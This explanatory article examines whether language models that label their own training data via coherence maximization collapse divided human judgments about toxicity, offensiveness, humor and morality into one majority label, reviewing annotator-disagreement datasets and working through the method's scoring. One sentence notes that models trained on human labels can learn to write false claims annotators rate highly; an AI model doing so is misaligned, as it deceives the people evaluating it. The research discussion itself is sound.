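# Do Language Models That Label Their Own Training Data Erase Minority Views on Contested Concepts?

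## What does it mean for a language model to label contested concepts itself?

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching a judgment to each of many examples so that a machine-learning system can learn to make such judgments itself. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are pieces of text and the judgments are labels like "toxic", "funny" or "the better of these two answers". People have traditionally done this work, but in 2025 researchers showed that a language model can do a good part of it alone, by searching for the set of labels that fit together best. However, people disagree about what is toxic or funny, so giving each item only one label must leave out some people's judgments.

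### One tweet, five annotators

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five American crowdworkers judge whether each of some 10,000 tweets was offensive. More than a quarter of the tweets split the annotators three to two. One example, lightly reworded to keep its writer anonymous, is "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", which three annotators found not offensive and two found offensive. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the team planted tweets with known answers in every batch and excluded workers who got too many of them wrong. They attributed the remaining splits mostly to real differences in how people read the tweets.

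*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers decide on the possible labels, collect annotations and then merge them, often by majority vote. Merging the five verdicts this way puts the tweet in the training file as "not offensive", its majority label, often called the gold label. In the file, it looks exactly like a tweet that all five annotators judged not offensive. Training on this file pushes a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) toward a confident "not offensive", even though the annotators were nearly evenly divided.

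Chat assistants are trained on a slightly different kind of label. Annotators pick the better of two outputs, and developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores outputs. They then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Suppose a forum moderator asks whether to remove the Fox News tweet, and three annotators prefer a reply that lets it stand while two prefer a reply that advises removal. The reward model learns to score the lenient reply somewhat higher, and reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to give it.

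Often there is no vote, because only one person labels each item. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment with this method, usually collected a single label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, although its labelers agreed with each other only 72% of the time. With a single label, a tweet like this one would get the minority's label two times in five. Over thousands of comparisons, such draws tend to average out. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects to this averaging because it assumes that a model should fit the "average" human preference, and so treats variation around the average as noise.

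### Taking the annotators out

A base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, can replace the five people without changes to the later steps. The developer supplies the tweets and a claim such as "this tweet is offensive", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" determine the labels. This is called self-labeling because a model produces the labels that it, or another model, then trains on.

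In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used labels from a language model to train an assistant. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on those labels, and used that reward model to train the assistant. When graded by a stronger reward model, the assistant on average matched a counterpart whose reward model was trained on production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

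One reason to have a language model do the labeling is that human labels are expensive. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by searching the web, a contractor took about ten minutes to compare two answers, and most of the contractors had a university degree. Human labels are also unreliable in ways that more money may not fix. A model trained on them can learn to imitate the annotators' mistakes, or to write false claims that annotators rate highly.

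People also judge some tasks badly no matter how long they take. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels reached about 80%, the same as a model trained on the true answers. Wen and colleagues worry more about future models whose work nobody can evaluate reliably, and human labels are no longer a workable standard for those models.

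Asking a base model about each item separately works poorly, and on the three main benchmarks in the same work it often did no better than guessing. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead scores the labels as a set. With a list of labeled tweets, for example, it checks the probability the base model gives each tweet's label when shown all the other tweets and their labels. The set scores well when each label is easy to predict from the rest, a property called mutual predictability. This tends to happen when all the labels follow a single idea. ICM starts with a handful of random labels, adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeps the changes that raise the score, and repairs pairs of labels that contradict each other. People still choose the items and word the question, but they don't supply any correct answers.

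### What one label leaves out

Offensiveness is a contested concept, meaning that careful annotators disagree about it in patterned ways, not only by mistake. The amount of disagreement alone doesn't show whether a concept is contested. Basile and colleagues cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement among graders was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but some of that disagreement may come from lack of skill, and a better-trained grader may be right. The two people who objected to the Fox News tweet, by contrast, may well object to other jokes about violence too, without being mistaken. People whose judgments on a contested concept share a pattern form a camp.

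Majority-view collapse is the replacement of a divided set of human judgments by the majority's judgment alone. Ordinary labeling already does this when a vote decides the tweet's label, so self-labeling would not introduce the problem, but it could make it harder to see. After a vote, the five verdicts may still be on file, and anyone who suspects that one group is regularly outvoted can count them. A base model that labels the tweet leaves only a single verdict. Because it must choose either "offensive" or "not offensive", it always drops one view, but whether that is regularly the minority's view is a harder, empirical question.

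The established alternative is perspectivist annotation, which keeps each annotator's label as data instead of merging the labels into one. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which developers gather many labels but may still reduce them to one, from a strong version, which keeps all of them for training or testing. If two of five annotators call a tweet offensive, the easiest way to keep all their labels is to put five copies of the tweet in the training file, three marked "not offensive" and two marked "offensive". A soft label is more compact and records the proportion, here 40% offensive.

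*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that asks systems to predict both the proportion of annotators who chose each label for an item and the label a particular annotator chose. Soft labels record only the proportions. They don't show whether the 40% who objected to one tweet are the same people as the 40% who objected to the next, so they can't identify groups of annotators who tend to agree. Keeping every annotator's label doesn't help people who were never in the pool either, and five American crowdworkers are a poor sample of any population.

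If the disagreement does survive the labeling, what should a finished assistant do with it? Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralistic alignment, the project of building AI systems that serve people with differing values.

- *Presenting several views* (Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion). Asked whether the tweet is offensive, the assistant answers that many readers take it as a joke, since the writer marks it as a metaphor, and that others object to any talk of burning down a news organization. It includes every "reasonable" answer, which covers answers that a significant part of the population would accept. A badly drawn range produces false balance.
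- *Adopting a requested view* (steerable pluralism). Told to judge as the stricter camp would, the assistant answers "offensive"; told to judge as the lenient camp would, it answers "not offensive". If the description of the camp is too broad, the answer may be a stereotype.
- *Matching the spread of opinion* (distributional pluralism). Over many askings the assistant answers "offensive" about 40% of the time, if the five annotators stand for the population it is meant to match. Somebody has to choose that population, and harmful opinions come out in proportion along with the rest.

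Each form requires different information from the labels. To present both views, a developer needs to know only that the second one exists and has real support. Matching the spread of opinion requires knowing what proportion of people hold each view, and adopting a camp's view requires some record of who judged what. The majority label supplies none of this, so an assistant trained on majority labels would have to get it elsewhere, most likely from what the base model learned from its training text. A developer also has to choose whose judgments define success. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a separate choice between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. An assistant could match the spread of American opinion on the tweet and still be wrong about how journalists would judge it.

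### Why offensiveness may not behave like arithmetic

Much of the favorable evidence on self-labeling comes from questions with one right answer. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the model marks proposed solutions to school math problems as true or false. A small Llama model trained on ICM's labels got 77.0% of new cases right, against 78.1% when trained on the correct labels. Coherence might work here because two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true, and ICM enforces that rule. Correct solutions also follow the same arithmetic, while wrong ones presumably go wrong in many unrelated ways, so the correct labeling should be the most coherent. People can also check a disputed label by redoing the calculation.

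This reasoning is weaker for the Fox News tweet. Opposite verdicts on a sum cannot both be right, but the five annotators disagreed about the tweet without any of them making an error. There may also be more than one consistent way to label the data. If a thousand tweets are labeled by the standard that an obvious figure of speech is harmless, each label is easy to predict from the others. The same is true under the standard that violent wording about a named target is offensive, but this tweet and many like it then get the opposite label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account, proves that methods of this family succeed when the base model's prior expectations are a good approximation of the process that generated the data. Sums have only one such process, but judgments of offensiveness may have a different one for each group of people who share a standard.

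The result is also harder to check. In Wen and colleagues' closest test to a contested concept, the task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, and they took the majority vote of four people as the right answer. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, against 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. This is a real gain in agreement with the majority, but it can't show what happened to the views of people who voted the other way.

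According to the hypothesis of majority-view collapse, consistency-based self-labeling of a contested concept generally settles on the majority's view, and the other views vanish. The reasoning is that a base model learns from text, so the labels easiest for it to predict will usually be those that follow the standard most writers apply. Even if this reasoning is right, the majority view among the people who wrote the training text may differ from the majority view among the people who annotated the tweet.

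The main rival hypothesis is that the method finds the most internally consistent view, which may not be the majority's. Suppose the two annotators who objected both followed a simple rule about violent wording, while the other three each had a different reason for not objecting. One noticed the word "metaphorically", one dislikes Fox News, and one is hard to offend. The minority's labels would then be easier to predict from each other, so a search for mutual predictability could well return them.

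ICM can recover a labeling rule only if the base model already picks out that rule readily, a property called salience. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, despite the consistent rule, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with poetic quality. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, lists this first among the method's limitations in its summary. ICM might likewise fail to recover a small group's unusual standard.

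Some evidence suggests that salience can override even the question the developer asks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) prompted models to sort political statements by factual correctness, but nearly every method they tried sorted them by political leaning instead. One of these was a method related to ICM that needs less compute and labels about as accurately. It also sorted the political statements by leaning, but it avoided a similar mistake with news comments, which most of the other methods tended to sort by toxicity regardless of the prompt. These results support the rival explanation indirectly, since the study did not run ICM itself.

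Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, complicate both hypotheses. They ran ICM separately for each of several personas. Each persona describes a group, such as a country or a party, whose view the model should give. With a large model, the resulting labels steered an assistant about as well as the groups' real majority answers did. A base model can evidently produce several coherent labelings of the same questions, at least when the prompt names the group. Nobody appears to have published the complementary test, which would run ICM on questions that divide known groups, without naming any group in the prompt, and count how often the labels match each group's answers.

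## How far do people disagree about toxicity, humor, offensiveness and morality?

Keeping a single label per item loses the most information when annotators disagree often and the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Researchers can check for both in datasets that keep every annotator's labels. The usual agreement statistics measure only how much people disagree, so they can be the same whether the minority is made up of the same people each time or different ones.

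### Measuring agreement

Suppose the five annotators of the Fox News tweet judge ten tweets. All five call two tweets offensive and four not offensive. The other four are jokes about violence. Three lenient annotators call these jokes not offensive, and two strict ones call them offensive.

Five annotators form ten pairs. When they split three to two on a tweet, six of those pairs disagree. Four of the ten tweets split this way, so the average disagreement is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard agreement statistic, compares this with the disagreement expected by chance. Of the 50 labels, 18 are "offensive" and 32 are "not offensive", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 18 × 32 / (50 × 49) = 0.47. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.47 = 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

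Now suppose that all five annotators share one standard instead of splitting into camps, but they click carelessly, and a different pair says "offensive" on each of the four jokes. The counts and alpha stay the same.

| | Two camps | Scattered carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Labels matching the majority, all five annotators | 84% | 84% |
| Labels matching the majority, lenient three | 100% | about 84% |
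| Labels matching the majority, strict two | 60% | about 84% |

When disagreement comes from scattered carelessness, a majority vote cleans up the data and overrules each annotator about equally often. When annotators fall into two camps, the vote adopts the lenient standard on every contested tweet. An analyst must check who agrees with whom to tell the two cases apart. In the two-camp case here, annotators agree with members of their own camp on all ten tweets, but with members of the other camp on only six.

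### Toxicity

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale, and each comment received five ratings. All five ratings matched for only 15% of the comments. Much of the disagreement was about degree, since only 7.5% of comments had ratings spread widely enough for the team to call it widespread disagreement.

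Some groups were consistently stricter. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. If someone who considers religion unimportant flags 30% of comments, an otherwise similar person who considers it very important would flag about 44%. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. These figures don't show whether religious and LGBTQ+ participants objected to the same comments. People who had been targets of toxic content also flagged more comments (1.48 times the odds), while people who had seen others targeted flagged fewer (0.78 times).

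In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 American raters each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters judged safety, which is a broader concept than toxicity. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them made the rater's verdict "unsafe". After the team discarded 19 raters for poor work, about 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

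Agreement was low even within racial groups. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports alphas between 0.145 and 0.215 for the five groups in this dataset. A safety expert also labeled every conversation, and the crowd's majority label differed from the expert's 34% of the time. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. Even when a developer keeps only one label per conversation, that label depends heavily on whom the developer asks.

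### Offensiveness

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset that includes offensiveness ratings of 1,500 Reddit comments. The 262 annotators came from a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Each comment received about nine ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.29. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic annotators. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did, while men and women did not differ significantly. These differences are modest for a five-point scale, but they are averages over all comments and could hide larger gaps on particular subjects.

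*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected offensiveness ratings from 4,309 annotators in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each of its 4,554 social media comments received at least three labels per region. Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed the same annotations, counting a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". Agreement (alpha) within a region ranged from 0.087 in the Sinosphere, the Chinese-influenced part of Asia, to 0.143 in North America. Agreement between each region and the rest of the world ranged from 0.087 to 0.113. People from the same region therefore agreed with each other only a little more than they agreed with outsiders.

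Men and women differed little overall in both American datasets on toxicity and offensiveness, but the datasets conflict on age. In Kumar and colleagues' data, people under 35 flagged more than those aged 35 to 44, and older groups did not stand out. In POPQUORN, the over-60s were the strictest. Kumar and colleagues found only a small effect of belonging to a racial or ethnic minority (1.13 times the odds of flagging). POPQUORN suggests one reason the effect is small. If Black annotators rate higher than White ones and Hispanic annotators rate lower, these differences will partly cancel out in a combined "minority" category.

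All of these teams chose difficult items. Kumar and colleagues drew 60% of their comments from the middle range of an automatic toxicity score, where a pilot had found less agreement. Davani and colleagues drew half of theirs from comments that had divided earlier annotators, and Pei and Jurgens favored borderline cases. The figures therefore probably overstate disagreement about ordinary text. They are a better guide to disagreement about borderline text whose label depends on which of two standards is used.

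### Humor and morality

Irony and sarcasm are closely related to humor, and two of the four datasets in the LeWiDi-2025 competition cover them. One contains 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. About five of the 506 annotators judged whether each reply was ironic. In the other, 872 people rated the sarcasm of about 7,000 English replies from 1 to 6. Even a "hi" in response to Steve's "hi!" received two ratings of 1, one of 2 and one of 3.

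The competition indirectly tests whether such differences follow a pattern. If annotators have stable personal standards, a system given someone's earlier labels should be able to predict that person's next one. On sarcasm, the best system's predictions were off by about 16% of the scale on average, compared with 24% for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent rating. On irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the same kind of baseline. Only the winning team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin.

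Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the irony task difficult. Judgments of irony may also have less of a personal pattern. The evidence that people fall into groups with shared views is therefore weaker for irony than for offensiveness. Neither irony nor sarcasm is quite the same as finding something funny.

Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether someone acted immorally. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022), a paper on judgments of social norms, warns that majority voting excludes the views of underrepresented annotators, such as older crowdworkers.

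Davani and colleagues had annotators label comments and then respond to 36 statements about moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. They sorted the annotators into six clusters with similar answers, and the mix of clusters varied by region. They conclude that individual moral values shape the regional differences in what people find offensive. However, the questionnaire measures general priorities, not how much people agree in judging particular acts.

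Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether each comment should be allowed online, a question closer to a moral judgment. About 30% of participants would not have removed any comment they saw, and a tenth of this group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". People can therefore agree that a comment is toxic and still disagree about what should be done about it.

### Telling patterns from carelessness

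The simplest safeguard is to catch raters who aren't doing the work. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each batch and dropped anyone who mislabeled even one. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These checks don't compare a rater's opinions with anyone else's.

Removing raters can still change who is in the pool. Comparing the DICES breakdowns before and after the removals shows that the team discarded 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters but 19 of the other 101. The numbers are small, and the discarded raters may well have been careless, but anyone comparing groups in the remaining data should know about the imbalance.

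It is riskier to treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor work. In the ten-tweet example, a filter that required 70% agreement with the majority would remove both strict annotators. The remaining three would agree perfectly, and alpha would rise from 0.49 to 1, but only because the filter had removed the stricter view from the dataset. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which proposes a model that predicts each annotator's labels separately, warns that developers could similarly misuse such a model to identify and exclude the annotators who differ most from the majority.

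Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, propose judging annotators by how consistent each person's labels are with one another. They show a language model ten of a person's labels, ask it to predict the rest, and treat the person as inconsistent if the predictions are poor. Some of the people this method flagged look careless. One marked a friendly remark about former students as offensive and a comment containing a racial slur as not offensive.

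Dutta and colleagues compared their method, which looks for annotators who contradict themselves, with CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by their agreement with others. On a sample of Kumar and colleagues' data, the lists of people the two methods flagged had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.40, where 1 means identical lists. Two unrelated filters that each flagged a random half of the pool would overlap by about 0.33, so disagreeing with others and contradicting oneself seem to be largely separate.

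The consistency test has weaknesses. Each person in that dataset rated only 20 comments, which leaves ten for testing the predictions. A person with a coherent but unusual standard may also be hard for a language model to predict. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the model could affect the scores and that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

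Re-annotation is a more direct way to tell mistakes from legitimate disagreement. One of the LeWiDi-2025 datasets, VariErr, covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label judged invalid is probably a mistake, while conflicting labels that are both judged valid are probably legitimate readings. The same design could work for offensiveness, although a strict annotator might reject a lenient explanation because the two annotators disagree about what counts as offensive.

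Researchers can also test whether disagreement is related to demographic group. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random grouping produces a value at least as extreme.

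On the offensiveness data, this index was 1.31 for North America, 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.22 for Western Europe. All three results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so carelessness alone can't explain them. The index was 1.00 for the Sinosphere as a whole but 2.23 for its annotators over 50.

On the chatbot conversations in DICES, neither age nor gender mattered significantly by itself. White men had the highest index, at 1.26, because they strongly favored "safe" over "unsafe". Their index was also the only one in that dataset that remained significant after the correction, and it is based on nine people.

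### Whose labels does the majority vote match?

Camps matter for majority voting only if one is outvoted more often than another. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested this on eight labeling tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They measured each annotator's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the ten-tweet example, the lenient annotators would score 1 and the strict ones 0.29.

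The majority label for joy matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had an agreement (kappa) below 0.3 with the majority label. Some of them may have been careless, but agreement also differed between groups in the sentiment data, which recorded annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant gap. The sentiment task was to judge whether a text is positive or negative, so the gap may be a different size for toxicity.

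Pei and Jurgens found a larger gap when they compared their annotators' ratings with the scores the same Reddit comments had received in an earlier dataset. The average rating by White annotators correlated with the earlier scores at 0.66, while the averages for Black and Asian annotators correlated at only about 0.4. They infer that White people probably did most of the original labeling. But group size may explain part of the difference. In a sample that mirrors the US population, more White annotators rate each comment, so their average contains less random error and will correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

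A classifier trained on such labels would tend to learn the standard of the people whose judgments the labels match best. A test scored against majority labels, like Wen and colleagues' test of helpfulness and harmlessness, may favor the same people.

### How much do demographics explain?

The gap of 0.05 between White and Black annotators in the sentiment data is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Many Black annotators must have agreed with the majority more than many White annotators did. Knowing someone's race would only slightly improve a guess about their labels.

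Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, became 22% more accurate when they set a separate threshold for each demographic group and 86% more accurate when they set one for each individual. Part of the individual gain may come from fitting quirks in each person's few ratings, but people in the same demographic group evidently still want quite different thresholds.

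The winning team in the 2025 competition also found that examples of an annotator's own past labels produced large gains on all the datasets, while demographic information made almost no difference. But another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a model could always learn from that person's past labels. Demographics might matter more for annotators with no past labels.

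People in the same demographic category sometimes don't share a standard. In DICES, Asian women agreed less with each other (alpha of 0.07) than with everyone else (0.13), whereas people with a common standard would agree more with each other. Analysts may therefore have to group people by how they label instead. This also affects any test of majority-view collapse, because comparing demographic averages could miss a minority whose members come from every demographic group.

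### Noise and unclear instructions

Even if these measurements are accurate, most of the disagreement could reflect bad data. Alphas near 0.1 within regions mean that even people from the same place agree only slightly more than chance would predict, as they would if they worked carelessly. Using their preferred threshold, Dutta and colleagues classed about 30% of annotators in the sample of Kumar and colleagues' data as inconsistent, and about 45% in a set of YouTube comments. Removing these annotators generally made each political group's collective judgment easier to predict. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

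The questions may also be vague. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked separate groups what they look for in an "offensive", a "hateful" or a "toxic" comment. About 60% of the answers about "toxic" mentioned insults, compared with about 43% for "offensive". In the main study, when all five raters considered a comment toxic to some degree, they chose identical categories for it, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time. Raters may therefore be answering different questions, whether or not their labels match.

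Groups may label text differently because their backgrounds affect how they perform the task, not only because their values differ. Pei and Jurgens gave other participants a reading-comprehension task with correct answers, and race and age predicted accuracy there too. They note that these gaps mirror known disparities in education and economic opportunity.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement. It reanalyzes DICES by fitting a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels. A rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. The paper then compares each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

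Some annotators misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would presumably have removed this disagreement. Other annotators objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without rejecting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts considered such replies safe, but the guidelines did not clearly cover them.

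Oesterling and colleagues also found group differences that look more like a conflict of standards. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before turning to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When the team compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote, most groups had some rules that flagged conversations the majority considered safe.

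These examples show that misunderstanding, vague guidelines and conflicting standards all occur in one dataset, but not how common each is. The analysis appears to include all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had discarded. Its rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so it can detect a group that is stricter than the majority but not one that is more lenient. The team notes that the analysis shows who disagrees about what but doesn't explain why.

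Better instructions may not resolve a disagreement over standards. Someone has to decide whether deflecting a harmful remark counts as safe, and annotators who follow that decision will give the same label even if some of them disagree with it. Higher agreement after a clarification could mean that annotators had misunderstood the question, or that they are now applying the given standard instead of their own.

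*Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation* (2024) describes two experiments in which 1,590 Democrats and Republicans judged whether statements were arguments and then estimated how others would judge them. The parties differed less in their estimates than in their own judgments. Many participants could apparently tell that their own answer was not typical, so simple misreading is a less likely explanation for the gap between the parties' judgments. The researchers recommend the estimates as less biased labels. However, these labels record what people believe the general view to be, so a minority that estimates it correctly will report the majority's answer.

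## How does coherence maximization arrive at one label per item?

ICM searches only among lists that give each item a single label. An item's label depends on how ICM scores these lists and how it searches for one with a high score.

### The score

Wen and colleagues give a list of labeled items, D, the score U(D):

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all items in D except i)

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

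Here xᵢ is an item, such as a tweet followed by the claim "This comment is toxic", and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". The base model reads all the other items with their labels, then reads xᵢ, and p is the probability it gives to yᵢ. The mutual predictability of the list, P(D), is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm is 0 at 100% and falls as the label becomes less likely, to −0.05 at 95%, −0.69 at 50% and −3.00 at 5%. One label that fits the others so poorly that it gets 5% therefore lowers P(D) as much as nearly 60 labels at 95%.

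The function c equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 when they don't, so I(D) counts contradictions. The sum runs over both orders of each pair, so a contradictory pair counts twice.

The weight α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels. At α = 50, raising one label's probability from 50% to 90% adds 29 points to the score, while removing a contradictory pair adds only 2. This imbalance may explain why maximizing the score alone left them with many contradictions and why they added a separate repair step.

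No part of the score measures how many people would agree with a label. Human opinion enters only through the base model's probabilities.

### The search

Four comments have 16 possible labelings, but a thousand comments have far too many to try. ICM borrows from simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck. It works as follows:

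1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabeled items that are logically related to labeled ones get a much higher chance.
3. Give the item whichever label the base model finds most probable in light of the other labeled items.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and take the one with the highest score.
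5. Keep the new list if its score is higher. If it is not, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is the "temperature". Then go back to step 2.

The search starts with a few randomly labeled items, a compromise between labeling none and labeling all of them. With no labeled examples, the base model did little better than guess. When Wen and colleagues labeled every item at the start, either randomly or with the model's first guesses, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

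The temperature at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. As it falls, the search becomes less likely to accept a change that lowers the score. The chance of accepting a 5-point drop falls from 61% at the beginning to 2% by the thousandth step.

Step 3 turns a 55% leaning into a full label. Suppose the base model gives "False" a probability of 55% for the Fox News tweet and 99% for a friendly thank-you. Both go into the list as "False", and the list doesn't record the probabilities. When the model labels later comments, it treats the tweet as an ordinary example of a comment that isn't toxic.

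Step 5 can delay this. Under the formula as written, adding a label at 55% lowers the score by about 30 points, so ICM will usually reject it and return the tweet to the pool unless the label makes the others easier to predict. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that examines ICM's components, suggests that rejection may lead ICM to label easy questions before hard ones. If so, contested comments would tend to get their labels late, after the clear cases have set a standard. Most items can't be delayed long, though, since ICM needed an average of only two to four tries per item on the three main benchmarks. The delay also doesn't preserve the uncertainty, because the tweet still enters the list as "True" or "False".

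Drawing labels at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, would preserve more. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proposes a method closely related to ICM that does this with a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The method has a parameter that can favor the more probable label. At the neutral setting, the tweet would be labeled "False" in 55% of draws, so a developer who kept many draws could see that it was a close call. At the extreme setting, the method makes the same choice as ICM.

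A developer might instead save the model's probabilities and flag the items near 50%. Canavan and colleagues tested whether scores from unsupervised methods can serve this purpose. They mixed solutions to math problems with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. Good scores would be extreme for the math and near the middle for the opinions. Their measure would be 50% if the scores for both had the same distribution, and near 100% if nearly all the variation came from the math. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%. One of them, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, ranked the math solutions well but gave overconfident scores to the opinions. The mixture is artificial, as they acknowledge, and they didn't test ICM itself. Still, the model's probability for a contested comment may not be near 50%.

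### Four comments

Take four short comments: "You're an idiot", "Thanks, this helped", the Fox News tweet, and "Someone throw that referee off a bridge, lol". Suppose the first is already labeled toxic and the second not toxic, and the base model gives each of these labels a 95% probability whatever the other labels are. For the last two comments, both jokes about violence, suppose the model gives a 45% probability to both being not toxic, 35% to both being toxic, and 10% to each of the two split labelings. These numbers are invented, but they allow an exact calculation.

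While the referee joke has no label, the tweet is 55% likely to be "not toxic" (45% plus 10%). Once the referee joke is labeled "not toxic", the tweet's figure rises to 45/55, or 82%. One close call can thus make the next one look much clearer. With α = 50, the possible labelings score as follows:

| Fox News tweet | Referee joke | Probability of each label given the rest | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|
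| Not toxic | Not toxic | 82%, 82% | −25 |
| Toxic | Toxic | 78%, 78% | −30 |
| Toxic | Not toxic | 18%, 22% | −166 |
| Not toxic | Toxic | 22%, 18% | −166 |

Both consistent standards score far better than either split. The lenient one scores slightly higher here only because the invented probabilities favor it.

ICM doesn't necessarily find the higher of the two. It starts with eight random labels, so all four comments already have one and the search can only revise them. Suppose the tweet starts as "toxic" and the referee joke as "not toxic". If ICM picks the tweet first, the joke's label makes "not toxic" more probable, and the list becomes lenient. If it picks the joke first, the tweet's label makes "toxic" more probable, and the list becomes strict.

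Once ICM reaches either list, it stays there. To get from the strict list to the lenient one, it would have to change one joke's label at a time and pass through a split labeling. It never proposes the first change, because each joke's current label is always the more probable one. A high temperature doesn't help, since temperature only affects whether ICM keeps a change it has proposed. Gibbs sampling at the neutral setting would keep moving between the lists. Over a long run, it would produce the lenient one about 45% of the time and the strict one about 35%.

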